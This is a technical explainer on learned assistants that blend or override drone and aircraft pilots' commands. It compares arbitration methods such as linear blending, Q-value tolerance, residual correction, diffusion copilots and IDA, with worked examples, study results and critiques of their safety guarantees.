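# Safety of learned assistants that change or override a pilot's commands in drones and aircraft

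## How pilot, learned agent and aircraft share control

A learned assistant for pilots is a program, usually a trained neural network, that can change a human pilot's commands before the vehicle carries them out. The pilot may sit in a cockpit or stand on the ground with a radio controller. Engineers call this arrangement shared control, or shared autonomy, because the human and the program both determine the command that reaches the motors or control surfaces. The idea is much older than modern machine learning. *Shared autonomy via deep reinforcement learning* (Reddy, 2018) traces it to a remotely operated manipulator that Ray Goertz developed in 1949. The newer assistants learn their rule for correcting the pilot from a very large number of simulated or recorded moments of flight, and nobody can read that rule directly from the code.

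Such a program is an assistive agent. An intervention is any moment when the vehicle executes something other than the pilot's command, whether because of the agent or a separate safety mechanism. An override is an intervention that replaces the pilot's command completely. Interventions can save a landing that the pilot was about to get wrong, but they can also take the vehicle somewhere the pilot would never have flown it.

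### A drone landing, step by step

Backman, Kulić and Chung (2022), in *Reinforcement Learning for Shared Autonomy Drone Landings*, built an assistant for people landing a small drone from a distance and tested it with 28 volunteers. Each volunteer stood 11 metres behind the middle of a grid of nine platforms, each half a metre square. An experimenter told the volunteer which platform to land on, but the assistant was not given the target. People judge depth badly from that distance, and the researchers lit the room so that volunteers could not use the drone's shadow to judge its position.

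Suppose the drone is already above the right platform, but the pilot thinks it hasn't got there yet and pushes the stick forward. The system turns the stick position into a requested velocity, say 0.6 metres per second forward. Two downward-facing depth cameras photograph the floor, and a first neural network compresses the pictures into a short list of numbers that encodes the shape of the scene and the places where all four of the drone's legs would fit. The drone's position and speed come from fourteen motion-capture cameras around the room, which a drone outdoors would not have.

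A second network, the agent itself, takes those numbers, the pilot's current command, the previous state and its own last output. It outputs its own velocity, up to 1.2 metres per second. The intended platform can be inferred only from how the pilot has been steering.

The arbitration rule in this system averages the velocities requested by the pilot and the agent. If the pilot asks for 0.6 forward and the agent for 0.4 backward, the drone moves forward at 0.1. The pilot and agent each have half the authority, so neither can fully override the other, though either can cancel the other out. Releasing the stick no longer guarantees a hover, because the pilot's request drops to zero and the drone still moves at half the speed the agent requests. Other arbitration rules leave the pilot's command unchanged until it looks bad enough.

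A safety filter should come after the arbitration rule, because it has to check the command the aircraft will execute. The laboratory had a rough equivalent, an automatic system that kept the drone inside a zone 6.8 metres across by first alerting the pilot and then forcibly taking control. It intervened for one volunteer, who was flying without the assistant and had accidentally headed out of bounds.

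The surviving command goes to the flight controller, the fast conventional software that keeps the drone in the air. The study drone ran an open-source controller called ArduPilot. PX4's *Controller Diagrams*, the documentation of another open-source controller, lays out a typical sequence:

1. A velocity loop compares the requested velocity with the measured one and computes an acceleration.
2. The controller converts that acceleration into a total thrust and a tilt, because a multicopter moves forward by leaning forward.
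3. An attitude loop turns the tilt error into a rotation rate, and a rate loop turns the rate error into a turning effort.
4. An allocation step divides thrust and turning effort among the motors.

On a fixed-wing aircraft, PX4's last steps are to compute a throttle setting and pitch angle from the desired airspeed and altitude, then move the ailerons, elevators and rudder. It reduces their deflection as airspeed rises because faster airflow makes them more effective.

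The drone then moves, and the pilot watches it and gives the next command. Shared control gets difficult at this point because the pilot corrects each command by looking at the effect of the last one, and part of that effect came from the agent. Reddy, Dragan and Levine (2018) warn in *Shared Autonomy via Deep Reinforcement Learning* that an agent which consistently ignores the pilot's input can make that input worse, since people steer by feedback. The loop worked well in the landing study, where the volunteers' success rate rose from 51.4% alone to 98.2% with the assistant, but the study was done in one room with perfect position data and no wind.

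### Policies, rewards and training

A policy is a function from situations to actions. The landing drone's policy takes in numbers describing the scene and outputs a velocity. Training adjusts the network's weights until the policy produces better actions, and there are two main ways to define "better".

In imitation learning, the developer records situations and what a skilled pilot did in each, then adjusts the policy to reproduce those choices. No one has to define good flying, but the examples give the policy little guidance in situations the pilot never encountered.

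Reinforcement learning trains a policy by trial and error. After every step the training program computes a reward, a number that scores what just happened, and it adjusts the policy to increase the expected total of future rewards, r₀ + γr₁ + γ²r₂ and so on. The discount factor γ, slightly below one, makes later rewards count for less. Backman and colleagues set it to 0.99 with a simulation step every 200 milliseconds, so a reward five seconds away counts for about 78% of its value.

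Their reward has five terms:

- a small penalty at every step for the difference between the agent's command and the pilot's, which discourages needless meddling (weight 0.375);
- a penalty for the distance between the landing point and the intended platform (weight 12);
- plus or minus one for landing with all four legs on a platform or not (weight 5);
- penalties on the square of the horizontal speed (weight 40) and of the vertical speed (weight 3.5), both growing as the drone nears the platform.

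Touching down half a metre from the target loses 6 points, and touching down while sliding sideways at half a metre per second loses 10. Because these penalties are added into one total, a policy that maximises the total will sometimes incur one of them to avoid another.

The agent trained on 16 simulated drones at once. They were flown by surrogate pilots, which are programs that imitate people of varying skill, aggressiveness, speed and willingness to follow the assistant. A second network, the critic, estimated the future reward of each action, and these estimates guided the agent's learning. During training, the critic's input included which platform was the true target, information the agent never received. When the researchers withheld the target from the critic too, the rate of correct and safe landings was only 55% at the end of training.

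Reddy and colleagues used a different method, Q-learning, in which a network estimates a value Q(s, a), the total future reward expected after taking action a in situation s. Training moves each estimate towards the reward just received plus the discounted value of the best next action. This suits an assistant because the values that rank the agent's own options also score the pilot's command, so an arbitration rule can be based on how much worse that command is than the best one available.

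The pilot is still needed because the pilot has information that the agent lacks. In one experiment, four people landed a real drone on a pad so that its camera pointed at a particular object, such as a red chair. The agent had the pad's coordinates but no data on which object the pilot wanted to watch. In a simulated moon-landing game that hid the landing site from the agent, the agent alone succeeded in 2.6% of attempts. A surrogate pilot with slow reactions succeeded in 15% alone. Adding the agent raised this to 28.7% and reduced crashes from 75% to 18.6%. With twelve human players, the pair again landed at the right site far more often than the agent alone, but also crashed more often.

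### Agents, autopilots, warnings and fixed limits

Several older kinds of cockpit automation superficially resemble assistants that change or override a pilot's commands. A conventional autopilot holds a heading, altitude or route that the pilot has selected. While it flies, the pilot normally gives no competing stick command, so there is no pilot input to blend with the autopilot's. A warning makes a noise or lights a lamp but does not move the controls. An advisory assistant proposes an action, but a human still has to carry it out.

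Flight-envelope protection comes closest to a learned agent because it changes what the pilot asked for, but it does so with fixed limits. For example, a drone's flight controller may cap speed at a set value even when the pilot pushes the stick all the way. Airliners with fly-by-wire controls, where computers interpret the pilot's inputs even in manual flight, can apply similar limits to bank angle and to the angle at which the wing meets the air. Engineers wrote these rules, a pilot can learn them from a manual, and a test team can check them one by one. A learned agent's corrections are harder to document and test because they depend on camera images, the pilot's recent behaviour and thousands of weights.

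An assistive agent acts on the commands of a pilot who is still trying to fly, and has to do so many times a minute. This, rather than the amount of authority it has, distinguishes it from Garmin's Emergency Autoland, which acts in place of a pilot who has stopped flying. When Autoland detects that the pilot is unable to fly, it can take over the entire aircraft, choose an airport, contact air traffic control and land. US, European and Brazilian authorities have approved a business jet equipped with it, according to AVweb's *Phenom 300EV Earns Triple Certification*. The European Union's aviation regulator, EASA, sorts AI systems along similar lines, on a scale from assistance through cooperation to advanced automation.

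### Hard limits, soft limits and the price of an error

A hard constraint must hold at every moment of every flight. For example, a drone that must stay at least five metres from bystanders has the constraint h(x) ≥ 0, where h(x) is its distance from the nearest bystander minus five metres. A soft constraint is one that training encourages, or that has to hold only on average. All five reward terms above are soft, so they penalise a hard landing but don't forbid it. A limit on the average also permits breaches. An operator who makes ten thousand flights a year can have ten breaches and still meet a limit of one per thousand flights.

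A mechanism that enforces a hard limit has to act before the vehicle reaches it. A drone that flies at 1.2 metres per second and can brake at 2 metres per second squared needs 0.36 metres to stop, and a delay of 0.2 seconds adds another 0.24 metres. The mechanism therefore has to keep the vehicle within the safe set, the states from which it can still obey the limit. How reliably it does this depends on the accuracy of its measurements and its assumptions about wind and braking.

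Mistakes in sharing control are hard to recover from in flight, partly because there is little time. The volunteers' landings began 1.4 metres up. At 0.6 metres per second, the fastest descent that Backman and colleagues counted as safe in their simulated trials, the drone reaches the platform in about two seconds. In that time, the agent can issue about ten commands and the pilot can react with thought perhaps once.

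When it is unclear which command is safe, a ground robot can usually stop, and a multicopter can hover while its battery and position sensing last. A fixed-wing aircraft can do neither because its wing needs moving air to produce lift, so its fallback must be a manoeuvre analysed in advance, such as a level turn.

A reporter who flew on an AI-controlled test aircraft for CNN's *AI is learning to fly airplanes* was legally a test subject, and the aircraft was marked "experimental". People on the ground beneath a drone or an aircraft are also at risk, usually without having signed any agreement to accept it.

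### What was flying at the end of 2026

Interventions are probably most common on consumer drones. Many camera drones, including models from DJI and Skydio, detect obstacles with onboard cameras and brake or steer around them while the pilot holds the stick forward. On many DJI models, the fast "Sport" mode turns this protection off. Manufacturers publish little about how much of this behaviour comes from trained networks rather than conventional geometric calculations. The task is narrower than the landing assistant's because avoiding a tree does not require guessing where the pilot wants to end up.

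The best-known project in crewed aircraft is from Merlin, a Boston company. On the CNN flight, its system flew a Cessna Caravan over Rhode Island to touchdown in a slight crosswind, with a test pilot in the left seat. A language model interpreted instructions from a mock air traffic controller, the test pilot said "Authorize", and the aircraft turned. This is closer to a supervised autopilot than to shared control, because the pilot approves actions and gives no stick commands for the system to alter.

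Merlin's system does not have final approval yet. Merlin (2026) announced in August that New Zealand's aviation authority had accepted evidence that the software in the company's flight control computer and radio communication system had been tested against its requirements, but the final stages were still ahead. The company singles out one learned function, language processing. *Merlin Gains New Zealand Design Authority* (Ryan, 2026) reports that later that month the company gained the right to approve certain aircraft design changes itself, but this does not certify the system. A military version for the C-130J transport passed a preliminary design review in March, according to Merlin (2026), and had not yet reached flight testing in May.

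In 2025 the US Air Force and Lockheed Martin also had trained agents fly missile-avoidance manoeuvres in the X-62A, a crewed experimental aircraft modified from an F-16. Aerospace America quotes one participant who found the ride "extremely nauseating". Air-Guardian, an MIT system that tracks a pilot's eyes and assists when their attention wavers, is still a research project. MIT News' *Virtual Co-Pilots And Beyond* mentions it among efforts to make air travel safer.

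Most other cockpit assistants only advise. Stanford University and the US Air Force Test Pilot School tested one that runs on an iPad and searches manuals and checklists when something goes wrong. To measure workload and diagnosis, the team had 24 pilots fly a Learjet 25 through two emergency scenarios, once without the assistant and once with it (Beach, 2026, *Stanford researchers and Air Force partner to test AI copilots*). The researchers were still analysing the results in January 2026, and no paper reporting them seems to have appeared since, so the trial does not yet show whether the advice helped. Murdock, an assistant from the start-up Beacon AI, also never takes control, according to Anews' *US Air Force tests AI-powered pilot assistant aboard military aircraft* (2026). It logged 20 hours on Air Force tankers in August and September.

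No regulator appears to have certified a learned component that can override the pilot of a crewed aircraft. In July 2026, Military & Aerospace Electronics' *How AI is already changing commercial aviation* said that commercial aviation has not handed flight-critical decisions to machine learning. European rules for AI in aviation were still a proposal that September, according to AVweb's *EASA Prepares for More AI in the Cockpit*. Even PilotEye, a camera-based traffic detector that looked likely to be certified first, can only alert the pilot. Its developer expected approval by the end of 2025, according to AIN's *situational intelligence certifiable ai empowering pilots* (2025). AOPA, the American aircraft owners' association, described it as still in certification in October 2025, and no approval seems to have been announced since.

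## How the agent decides when and how far to change a command

An assistive agent needs a rule for when to change the pilot's command and by how much. Backman and colleagues' landing drone used about the simplest rule possible, an equal average of the pilot's and the agent's commands. Other researchers had already been looking for alternatives for years, because averaging has a fault that better training of the agent doesn't fix. Most of the rules they proposed between 2018 and 2024 fix a defect in an earlier rule, but each has a weakness of its own.

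### Blending the two commands

Linear blending multiplies each command by a weight and adds the results:

u = K_h·u_h + K_R·u_R

Here u_h is the pilot's command, u_R is the agent's, and the weights K_h and K_R normally add up to one. The rule needs no estimate of what the pilot wants or of how dangerous either command is. *Generalized Shared Control versus Classical Shared Control* (Trautman, 2016) describes it as the de facto standard in shared control, and the rule's simplicity helps explain why.

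Suppose a drone is flying towards a tree. The pilot steers left (−1) and the agent steers right (+1), and either command alone would miss the trunk. With equal weights, the result is 0.5 × (−1) + 0.5 × (+1) = 0, so the drone keeps flying straight at the tree. Giving the pilot 70% of the authority produces −0.4, which might clear a thin trunk but hit a thick one. Completely removing the problem requires giving one side all the authority, which means not blending the commands at all.

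In *Assistive Planning in Complex, Dynamic Environments* (2015), Trautman warned that a linear blend of two safe inputs can produce an unsafe path, because it allows for only one future path from the pilot and one from the machine, although each may have several good ones.

A collision safeguard that ignores any pilot input that looks unsafe can discard a correct command. Trautman gives an example with a ground robot in a corridor, where a crowd is waiting for a lift. The operator hears that the lift is coming, knows the crowd is about to clear, and steers straight ahead. The robot's sensors cannot pick up this cue and detect only people in the way, so the safeguard discards the command. The robot moves aside along the wall and ends up caught at the edge of the moving crowd.

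Trautman proposes estimating a joint probability for the paths of the pilot, the vehicle and the obstacles, then following the most probable combination. Near the tree, "both go left" and "both go right" would be likely combinations, but "pilot goes left, vehicle goes straight on" would not. Trautman reports a proof that this method is optimal for safety, efficiency and agreement with the operator. However, it is optimal only relative to the probability model, which must be approximated, and the examples in the 2016 paper are thought experiments rather than trials.

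The same averaging can happen inside a learned agent before any blending. *Generative Modeling Perspective for Control and Reasoning in Robotics* (Yoneda, 2024) describes a network that learns to steer from expert drivers, some of whom avoid an obstacle by going left and others by going right. Such training usually penalises the square of the error. If half the experts steered left (−1) and half steered right (+1), predicting straight ahead (0) gives a squared error of 1 on every example, while predicting −1 gives 0 on half of them and 4 on the rest, an average of 2. The network therefore learns to drive into the obstacle, which none of the experts did.

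### Accepting any command that is good enough

Reddy and colleagues avoided averaging in 2018 by making the agent choose one whole action from a list. The choice rests on the Q-values from their network, with the pilot's current input counted as part of the situation s. The rule discards actions whose value is too low and executes whichever remaining action is most similar to the pilot's:

choose the a most similar to a_h, among those with Q′(s, a) ≥ (1 − α)·Q′(s, a*)

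In this formula, a_h is the pilot's action, a* is the best one, and Q′ is an action's value minus the lowest value of any available action. The tolerance α runs from 0, where the agent always executes the best action, to 1, where it always executes the pilot's command.

For example, three actions might have values of 10 (the best), 7 (close to what the pilot asked for) and 4 (the pilot's own command). If 4 is the lowest value available, subtracting it from each value leaves 6, 3 and 0.

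- At a tolerance of 0.4 the threshold is 0.6 × 6 = 3.6. Only the best action passes, so it replaces the pilot's command.
- At a tolerance of 0.6 the threshold is 0.4 × 6 = 2.4. The action worth 7 now passes as well, and the vehicle executes it because it is closer to the pilot's.

The pilot's own command would pass only at a tolerance of 1. However, the subtraction makes the rule more lenient whenever one of the available actions is disastrous, which will often be the case close to the ground. If a fourth action, such as full thrust towards the ground, is added with a value of −90, the adjusted values become 100, 97, 94 and 0, and the threshold at a tolerance of 0.4 is 60. The pilot's command now passes unchanged, although it is exactly as bad as before. A given tolerance therefore doesn't correspond to a fixed level of risk.

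The similarity measure is also crude because it only counts the parts of the two actions that match. If the pilot asks for left, "right" and "no sideways thrust" are equally dissimilar. The rule also needs a short list of separate actions (six in the moon-landing game, 18 on the drone), whereas a real control stick moves continuously.

The best tolerance depends on the pilot. In simulation, Reddy and colleagues got the best results at about 0.5 for surrogate pilots that were slow or made random errors, and at 0 for one that only signalled the direction of the landing site and never used the main engine. For their twelve human players, they chose 0.6 by judgement, and the agent took over completely whenever a player pressed no key. Players found that the agent helped them avoid crashes, but that it was somewhat inconsistent and stabilised the lander too aggressively, which slowed the descent.

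In the flights with a real drone, the researchers set the tolerance to 1 whenever the pilot pressed a key and to 0 otherwise, so they did not test intermediate values. Every pressed command reached the drone unchanged, and the agent flew only when the pilot let go. The four volunteers typically turned the drone until the camera pointed at the right object, then left the landing to the agent. This division of labour is sensible, but the agent could not stop a pilot from steering into danger.

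### Adding the smallest correction

A continuous stick suggests a different approach. Schaff and Walter (2020), in *Residual Policy Learning for Shared Autonomy*, had the agent output a correction a_r, which the system adds to the pilot's command a_h. Training looks for the smallest average correction that keeps flights good enough:

minimise E[‖a_r‖] subject to J > d

J is the expected total reward, or return, and d is a threshold that the designer picks. The reward includes only terms that apply whatever the pilot's goal is, mainly penalties for crashing and flying out of bounds, so the agent doesn't need to infer the goal. Without the first half of the formula, the agent could satisfy the second half by cancelling every command and hovering.

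This is a soft constraint because J is an average, so a policy can satisfy it and still crash on some flights. Suppose a flight without a crash scores +1, a crash scores −1, and the threshold is 0.8. A policy that crashes once in every 20 flights averages 0.95 − 0.05 = 0.9, which satisfies the constraint. During training, a multiplier λ sets the weight of the return relative to the size of the corrections. λ rises while the average return is below the threshold and falls once the return is above it. Training then pushes towards smaller corrections, even if some flights still crash.

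The average also depends on who was flying during training. Schaff and Walter trained several agents for a simulated drone, each with a different surrogate pilot. One agent trained with a surrogate that took random actions half the time, and it cut that surrogate's crash rate from 21.2% to 0.2%. When the researchers paired the same agent with networks that imitated real novices, 75.8% of flights still crashed, compared with 90% without the agent's help.

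An agent can lower the crash rate but also keep the pilot from reaching the target. One agent reduced the crash rate of a slow-reacting surrogate pilot from 23.4% to 0.8%, but the share of flights that reached the target fell from 67.6% to 6%. The agent stabilised the drone so strongly that the pilot could hardly move it. The constraint allows this because the reward includes nothing for reaching the target. Only the preference for small corrections counteracts it, and here that preference was too weak.

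The same effect appeared in a milder form when people flew the drone. Sixteen volunteers flew a simulated drone to a floating target while small random forces imitated gusts of wind. Each flew 20 test episodes with the agent and 20 with a placebo that changed nothing, without knowing which was which. The agent had learned with networks that imitated 14 novices. On average, it raised the success rate and significantly reduced crashes. Individually, 11 of the 16 volunteers crashed significantly less often and seven succeeded significantly more often. But the agent often overrode commands to stabilise the drone, and more flights ran out of time. On a real drone, unlike in a simulator, such flights would also use up battery. The volunteers still rated the agent as more helpful and more trustworthy than the placebo.

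### Penalising each intervention

Another way to protect the pilot's authority is to count interventions and make them expensive. Tan, Koleczek and colleagues (2021), in *On Optimizing Interventions in Shared Autonomy*, tried two versions with simulated pilots, in the moon-landing game and in *Super Mario Bros.*

The first approach gives the agent a budget of, say, 20 interventions per flight. Once the agent has used them up, the system executes whatever the pilot commands. The paper calls this a hard constraint, which is accurate for the number of interventions but not for the vehicle's safety. If the pilot makes a fatal mistake just after the twentieth intervention, the agent cannot correct it.

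The second version subtracts a penalty λ from the reward whenever the executed action differs from the pilot's. Choosing λ by hand is difficult because the right size depends on the scale of the other rewards, so Tan and colleagues let training adjust it:

λ ← λ − η·(c − I)

I is 1 if the agent intervened at that step and 0 if not, c is the intervention rate the user will accept, and η is a small step size. With c = 0.1, every intervention raises the penalty by 0.9η and every step without one lowers it by 0.1η. These changes balance when the agent intervenes in one step out of ten. Like Schaff and Walter's threshold, this method controls the average intervention rate, so interventions can still cluster in one bad flight.

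Both versions count a slight nudge and a complete reversal as one intervention each, and they penalise a rescue as heavily as an unnecessary intervention. In *Shared Autonomy with IDA*, McMahan, Peng and colleagues (2024) argue that only unnecessary interventions should be penalised. In their simulations with a surrogate pilot that made random errors, 58% of landings succeeded with the penalty method and 83% with their own rule, using the same type of network. This result probably deserves somewhat less weight because the researchers were testing their own method.

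### Diffusion copilots

The rules so far need a reward, and most also need a surrogate pilot during training. *To the Noise and Back* (Yoneda, Sun and colleagues, 2023) presents a method that needs neither. Its agent, called a copilot, learns only from recordings of expert flights with the goal deleted. The agent is a diffusion model, the type of network behind many image generators. It learns to turn random noise, step by step, into commands that resemble those experts gave in a similar situation.

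To assist a pilot, the system first damages the pilot's command by mixing in random noise ε:

noisy command = √ᾱ·a_h + √(1 − ᾱ)·ε

The number ᾱ falls from nearly 1 towards 0 as the system adds more steps of noise to the pilot's command. The model then removes the noise in the same number of steps, which moves the command towards something an expert might have done. The diffusion ratio, which is the fraction of the full noising process that the system runs, sets the agent's authority. A ratio of 0 leaves the pilot's command unchanged, while a ratio of 1 erases it completely, so the agent flies like one of the experts towards a goal the pilot didn't choose.

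Near the tree, the experts' commands cluster at −1 and +1. Suppose the pilot pushes weakly left, at −0.3, and the noise has a standard deviation of one before scaling. With ᾱ = 0.9, the noisy command averages −0.28 with a standard deviation of 0.32, so it stays on the left about 82% of the time. A firm left command of −1 would stay there more than 99% of the time. With ᾱ = 0.1, the weak command stays on the left only 54% of the time. If removing the noise then moves the command to the cluster on its own side, the aircraft swerves clear of the tree in that direction.

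The method therefore deals with the averaging problem but introduces randomness. The system draws new noise at every time step, so the same command in the same situation can produce different movements. Weak or hesitant commands are the most likely to be reversed.

Experiments with different ratios show the trade-off. In a simple task with one goal on the left and one on the right, moderate ratios helped a surrogate pilot reach the left-hand goal far more often. As the ratio approached 1, the vehicle went to each goal about equally often, whatever the pilot wanted. In the moon-landing game, success rose with the ratio to a peak and then declined. With the agent, seventeen volunteers landed successfully in 32.4% of attempts, up from 1.8% without it, but they still crashed in 61.2%, down from 98.2%.

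Yoneda and colleagues cite a formula that bounds how far the agent's command can stray from the pilot's. The bound holds only with a chosen probability, and it was derived for a somewhat different type of diffusion model. The size of a change is also the wrong measure of safety, because a small change close to the ground can do more harm than a large one at altitude. The method also assumes that the expert recordings contain whatever the pilot is trying to do, so it would pull a pilot with an unusual but sound plan towards a more ordinary one.

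### Overriding only when every goal agrees

A diffusion copilot modifies every command, including good ones. McMahan and colleagues tested this in a simulated reaching task with a two-jointed arm. An expert surrogate pilot hit 18.8 targets a minute alone but none with the copilot active throughout, perhaps because the copilot could not infer the exact target from the pilot's commands.

Their remedy, Interventional Diffusion Assistance or IDA, keeps the diffusion copilot but adds a test before its command can replace the pilot's. A separate network, trained as an expert that does know the goal, estimates the value of both commands for each goal the pilot might have. The score is

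A = average over all goals g of sign[Q(s, a_c | g) − Q(s, a_p | g)]

where a_c is the agent's command, a_p is the pilot's, and the sign is +1 if the agent's is better for that goal and −1 if it is worse. The agent overrides only when A = 1, which means its command is better for every goal considered. Otherwise the pilot's command passes untouched.

Suppose there are four landing pads:

| Possible goal | Value of agent's command | Value of pilot's command | Sign |
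|---|---|---|---|
| Pad 1 | 8 | 5 | +1 |
| Pad 2 | 7 | 6 | +1 |
| Pad 3 | 9 | 2 | +1 |
| Pad 4 | 3 | 4 | −1 |

The score is (1 + 1 + 1 − 1)/4 = 0.5, so the agent does not override the command. This is reasonable, since the pilot may well be heading for pad 4. A command that would tip the vehicle over is bad for all four pads, so the agent would replace it without knowing which pad the pilot wants.

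Using only the sign lets small differences in value decide whether the agent overrides the pilot. If the agent's command for pad 4 were worth 4.1 instead of 3, a difference of 0.1 would raise the score to 1 and give the agent full control. A slightly wrong estimate for one pad can also block an override that would prevent a crash. Adding goals to the list can only make overrides rarer, because the agent's command has to be better for every goal. Leaving a goal out is riskier, because if the pilot's real destination isn't on the list, the agent's command can be rated better for every listed goal and override a pilot who is flying correctly.

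The values estimate what happens if an expert flies from the next moment on, but in practice the same pilot keeps flying. A command that an expert could easily recover from may therefore pass the test and still lead a novice to crash.

Eight people with no experience of the task tried the rule in the moon-landing game. Each played 90 episodes alone, 90 with the diffusion copilot always active and 90 with IDA, without being told which mode was on.

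| Outcome | Pilot alone | Constant copilot | IDA |
|---|---|---|---|
| Landed at the goal | 14.0% | 68.2% | 91.7% |
| Crashed | 85.8% | 3.6% | 8.2% |
| Ran out of time | 0.0% | 13.8% | 0.1% |
| Landed elsewhere | 0.2% | 14.4% | 0.0% |

IDA was clearly the most successful rule, and participants found it the easiest to fly with. They felt they had about as much influence over the lander as when flying alone. Most overrides came at the start of an episode, when the game gives the lander a random push, or just before touchdown.

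But IDA crashed more than twice as often as the constant copilot. The percentages correspond to about 59 crashes in 720 episodes with IDA and 26 in 720 with the constant copilot. McMahan and colleagues did not test whether this difference was statistically significant. With eight people and reported standard errors of 5.1 and 2.4 percentage points, it could be chance. If it is real, a plausible reason is that the constant copilot made many attempts end in hovering or in a landing somewhere else, while IDA let people continue towards the goal. Which is better depends on how harmful each kind of failure is. A delivery company might prefer IDA's results, but someone standing under the drone would care much more about the crash rate, though a landing in the wrong place could harm them too.

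The constant copilot may also have been at a disadvantage. McMahan and colleagues ran it at a diffusion ratio of 0.2, which they described as the best setting from the earlier work. Yoneda and colleagues used 0.2 for a block-pushing task, but 0.4 for their moon-landing results with surrogate pilots. A higher ratio might have made the constant copilot compare better or worse.

### What the IDA theorem covers

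McMahan and colleagues also offer a theorem, which they describe as a safety and performance guarantee. Under the theorem, IDA should do at least as well as the pilot alone when the pilot is nearly perfect, and at least as well as the copilot when the pilot is very poor. Both claims concern expected return, so even if they hold, they don't limit how badly a single flight can go.

The first statement comes from a more general bound:

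J(IDA) ≥ J(pilot) − β·R·(γ/(1 − γ))²·D

β is a weighted measure of how often the agent overrides, R is the range of the reward at each step, γ is the discount factor, and D measures how much the pilot's and the agent's choices differ, from 0 to 2. The proof then lets β go to zero, on the grounds that a nearly perfect pilot gives the agent nothing to correct. The subtracted term vanishes and the guarantee remains. But a system that never overrides is just the pilot flying alone, so in that limit the result is close to a tautology.

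Between the two extremes, the bound is very loose. With γ = 0.99, the discount factor of the landing drone, and rewards between 0 and 1, R is 1 and no policy can earn more than 100 in total. If β is 0.1 and D is 1, the subtracted term is 0.1 × 99² ≈ 980. The theorem then guarantees only that IDA loses no more than 980 points, although the largest possible loss is 100. With these values of γ and R, the bound is informative only if β × D is below about 0.01.

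The second statement has a more basic problem, because its proof wrongly assumes that whenever the agent does not override, the pilot's command is at least as good as the agent's for every goal. In the example with four pads, the score is 0.5 and the agent does not override, yet the pilot's command is worse than the agent's for three of the four. The rule guarantees only that the pilot's command is at least as good for *some* goal. If a pilot means to reach pad 1 but steers perfectly towards pad 4, the pilot is performing very badly, yet IDA would let every command through. The argument given therefore does not show that IDA does at least as well as the copilot.

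Part of the first statement still holds, by a simpler argument. Suppose the real goal is on the list, the value estimates are correct, and the pilot's command is the best possible one for that goal. Then the agent's command can't be better for every goal, so the agent never overrides. This property is useful for protecting good pilots from interference, but it doesn't guarantee that the agent will keep bad pilots from crashing.

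### Work from 2025 and 2026

Newer research mostly concerns robot arms and cars, and it still uses old rules alongside new ones. *Shared Autonomy for Proximal Teaching* (2025) uses fixed blending, an older rule, to teach people to drive, and mentions related work on training novices to fly air taxis. The survey *Human-Centered Shared Autonomy for Motor Planning, Learning, and Control Applications* (2025) describes a move from hand-written arbitration rules to learned ones. It says that choosing how much to assist is hard because too little assistance leaves the user with a high workload and too much weakens their sense of control.

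Several projects improve the methods above without changing their logic. *FlashBack* (2025) speeds up the diffusion copilot with a consistency model, a network that removes noise in far fewer steps. It performed about as well as the original in the moon-landing game, and ten people used it to insert pegs with a real robot. For residual corrections, *Efficient and Reliable Teleoperation through Real-to-Sim-to-Real Shared Autonomy* (2026) replaces the surrogate pilot with one that looks up the most similar recorded moments and copies what the person did. Networks that imitate people need a lot of data, and they become unreliable when an agent's corrections lead to situations the recordings don't cover. Agents trained with the new surrogate worked on a real robot arm in delicate manipulation tasks.

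Other methods change how the weights in a blend are set. *SAPS* (2026) combines a human operator's commands with those of a large pretrained robot model, and compares full takeover and 50/50 blending with a blend weighted by how well the two commands agree. Agreement is often measured by the cosine of the angle between the commands, which is 1 for the same direction and −1 for opposite ones. If disagreement reduces the agent's share, the pilot who steers left around the tree keeps nearly all the authority, which avoids the averaging problem. But this also removes most of the protection, because an agent that is right about a pilot's mistake will disagree with the pilot.

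*Capability-Aware Arbitration for Semantic Intent-Based Shared Control* (2026) bases assistance on the agent's capability as well as its confidence about the operator's intent. An agent can be certain of what the operator wants but do it badly, particularly in a situation unlike its training. Twelve people used a robot under four rules: manual control, a fixed 50/50 blend, assistance based on confidence about intent, and assistance based on both confidence and capability. Half of the 192 trials were in unfamiliar conditions. Everyone did the manual trials first, so any advantage of assistance over manual control could be partly due to practice.

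A bigger change is to arbitrate between plans instead of stick positions. *SAFe-Copilot* (Nguyen, Aasi and colleagues, 2025) gives a vision-language model, which processes images and text together, three camera pictures and a written description of the driver's actions and the automated plan. The model infers the driver's intention, then picks one of the plans or composes a third. In one case, an open car door blocks the lane while traffic approaches. The driver swerves left, and the model combines that intention with the automation's caution into a single manoeuvre, which averaging the two steering angles would not do. People who reviewed the system's decisions agreed with 92% of them, but all the driving took place in a simulator. A drone that receives a new command every fifth of a second would need such judgements very quickly, or a faster rule to use between them.

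*Barrier Functions Against Safety Drift in Shared Control* (Uzun and Yildiz, 2026), the work closest to aircraft, simulates an F-16 holding a commanded pitch angle. It examines a fault that can affect any rule that adapts to the pilot. Suppose the system adjusts its assistance to keep the pilot's workload within limits, and derives those limits from the flight itself. If a broken sensor makes the assistance harmful, that assistance changes the flight, which shifts the limits and allows the harmful assistance to continue.

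One way to stop the workload limits from drifting is to run a second simulation alongside the real flight. It starts from the same point, but a mathematical model of the pilot flies it without assistance. The system takes its workload limits from this unassisted flight and also restricts how far the real flight may depart from it. Among the commands that meet these limits, the system applies the one closest to the assistance's output. At least one such command always exists, because switching the assistance off meets every limit. In simulations with four kinds of severely faulty assistance, the limits no longer drifted.

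The proof assumes that the aircraft and pilot follow simple linear equations, and that a well-trained pilot keeps the aircraft stable without help. IDA and the residual agents assume the opposite about the pilot. Switching the assistance off is a sensible last resort for a trained F-16 pilot, but the eight novices in the moon-landing game would have crashed 86% of the time without it.

None of these 2025 and 2026 projects involved flying a real drone or aircraft. Of the researchers whose rules are described here, only Reddy and colleagues tested their own rule in real flight. They did so indoors with four volunteers, at the two extreme settings of the tolerance.

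## Wrong guesses about the pilot's goal and unfamiliar conditions

Every arbitration rule rests on an assumption about what the pilot is trying to do. The designer may state it explicitly, as a list of landing pads, or it may be implicit in the behaviour of the surrogate pilots used in training. If the assumption is wrong, the agent can fly a smooth, accurate landing that the pilot was trying to avoid. Unfamiliar sensors, scenery or air conditions can cause the agent to fail even when it has the goal right.

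### Inferring a goal from the stick

Systems that infer goals explicitly often use Bayes' rule. *Human-Centered Shared Autonomy for Motor Planning, Learning, and Control Applications* gives the example of ARAS, which reads a short run of the user's commands together with a picture from an overhead camera. It updates the probability of each possible goal and then helps with the likeliest one. In general form, the update is

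P(g | u₁ … uₙ) ∝ P(g) · P(u₁ | g) · … · P(uₙ | g)

P(g) is the probability of goal g before the pilot touches the stick. P(u | g) is the probability that a pilot with that goal would give command u in the current situation.

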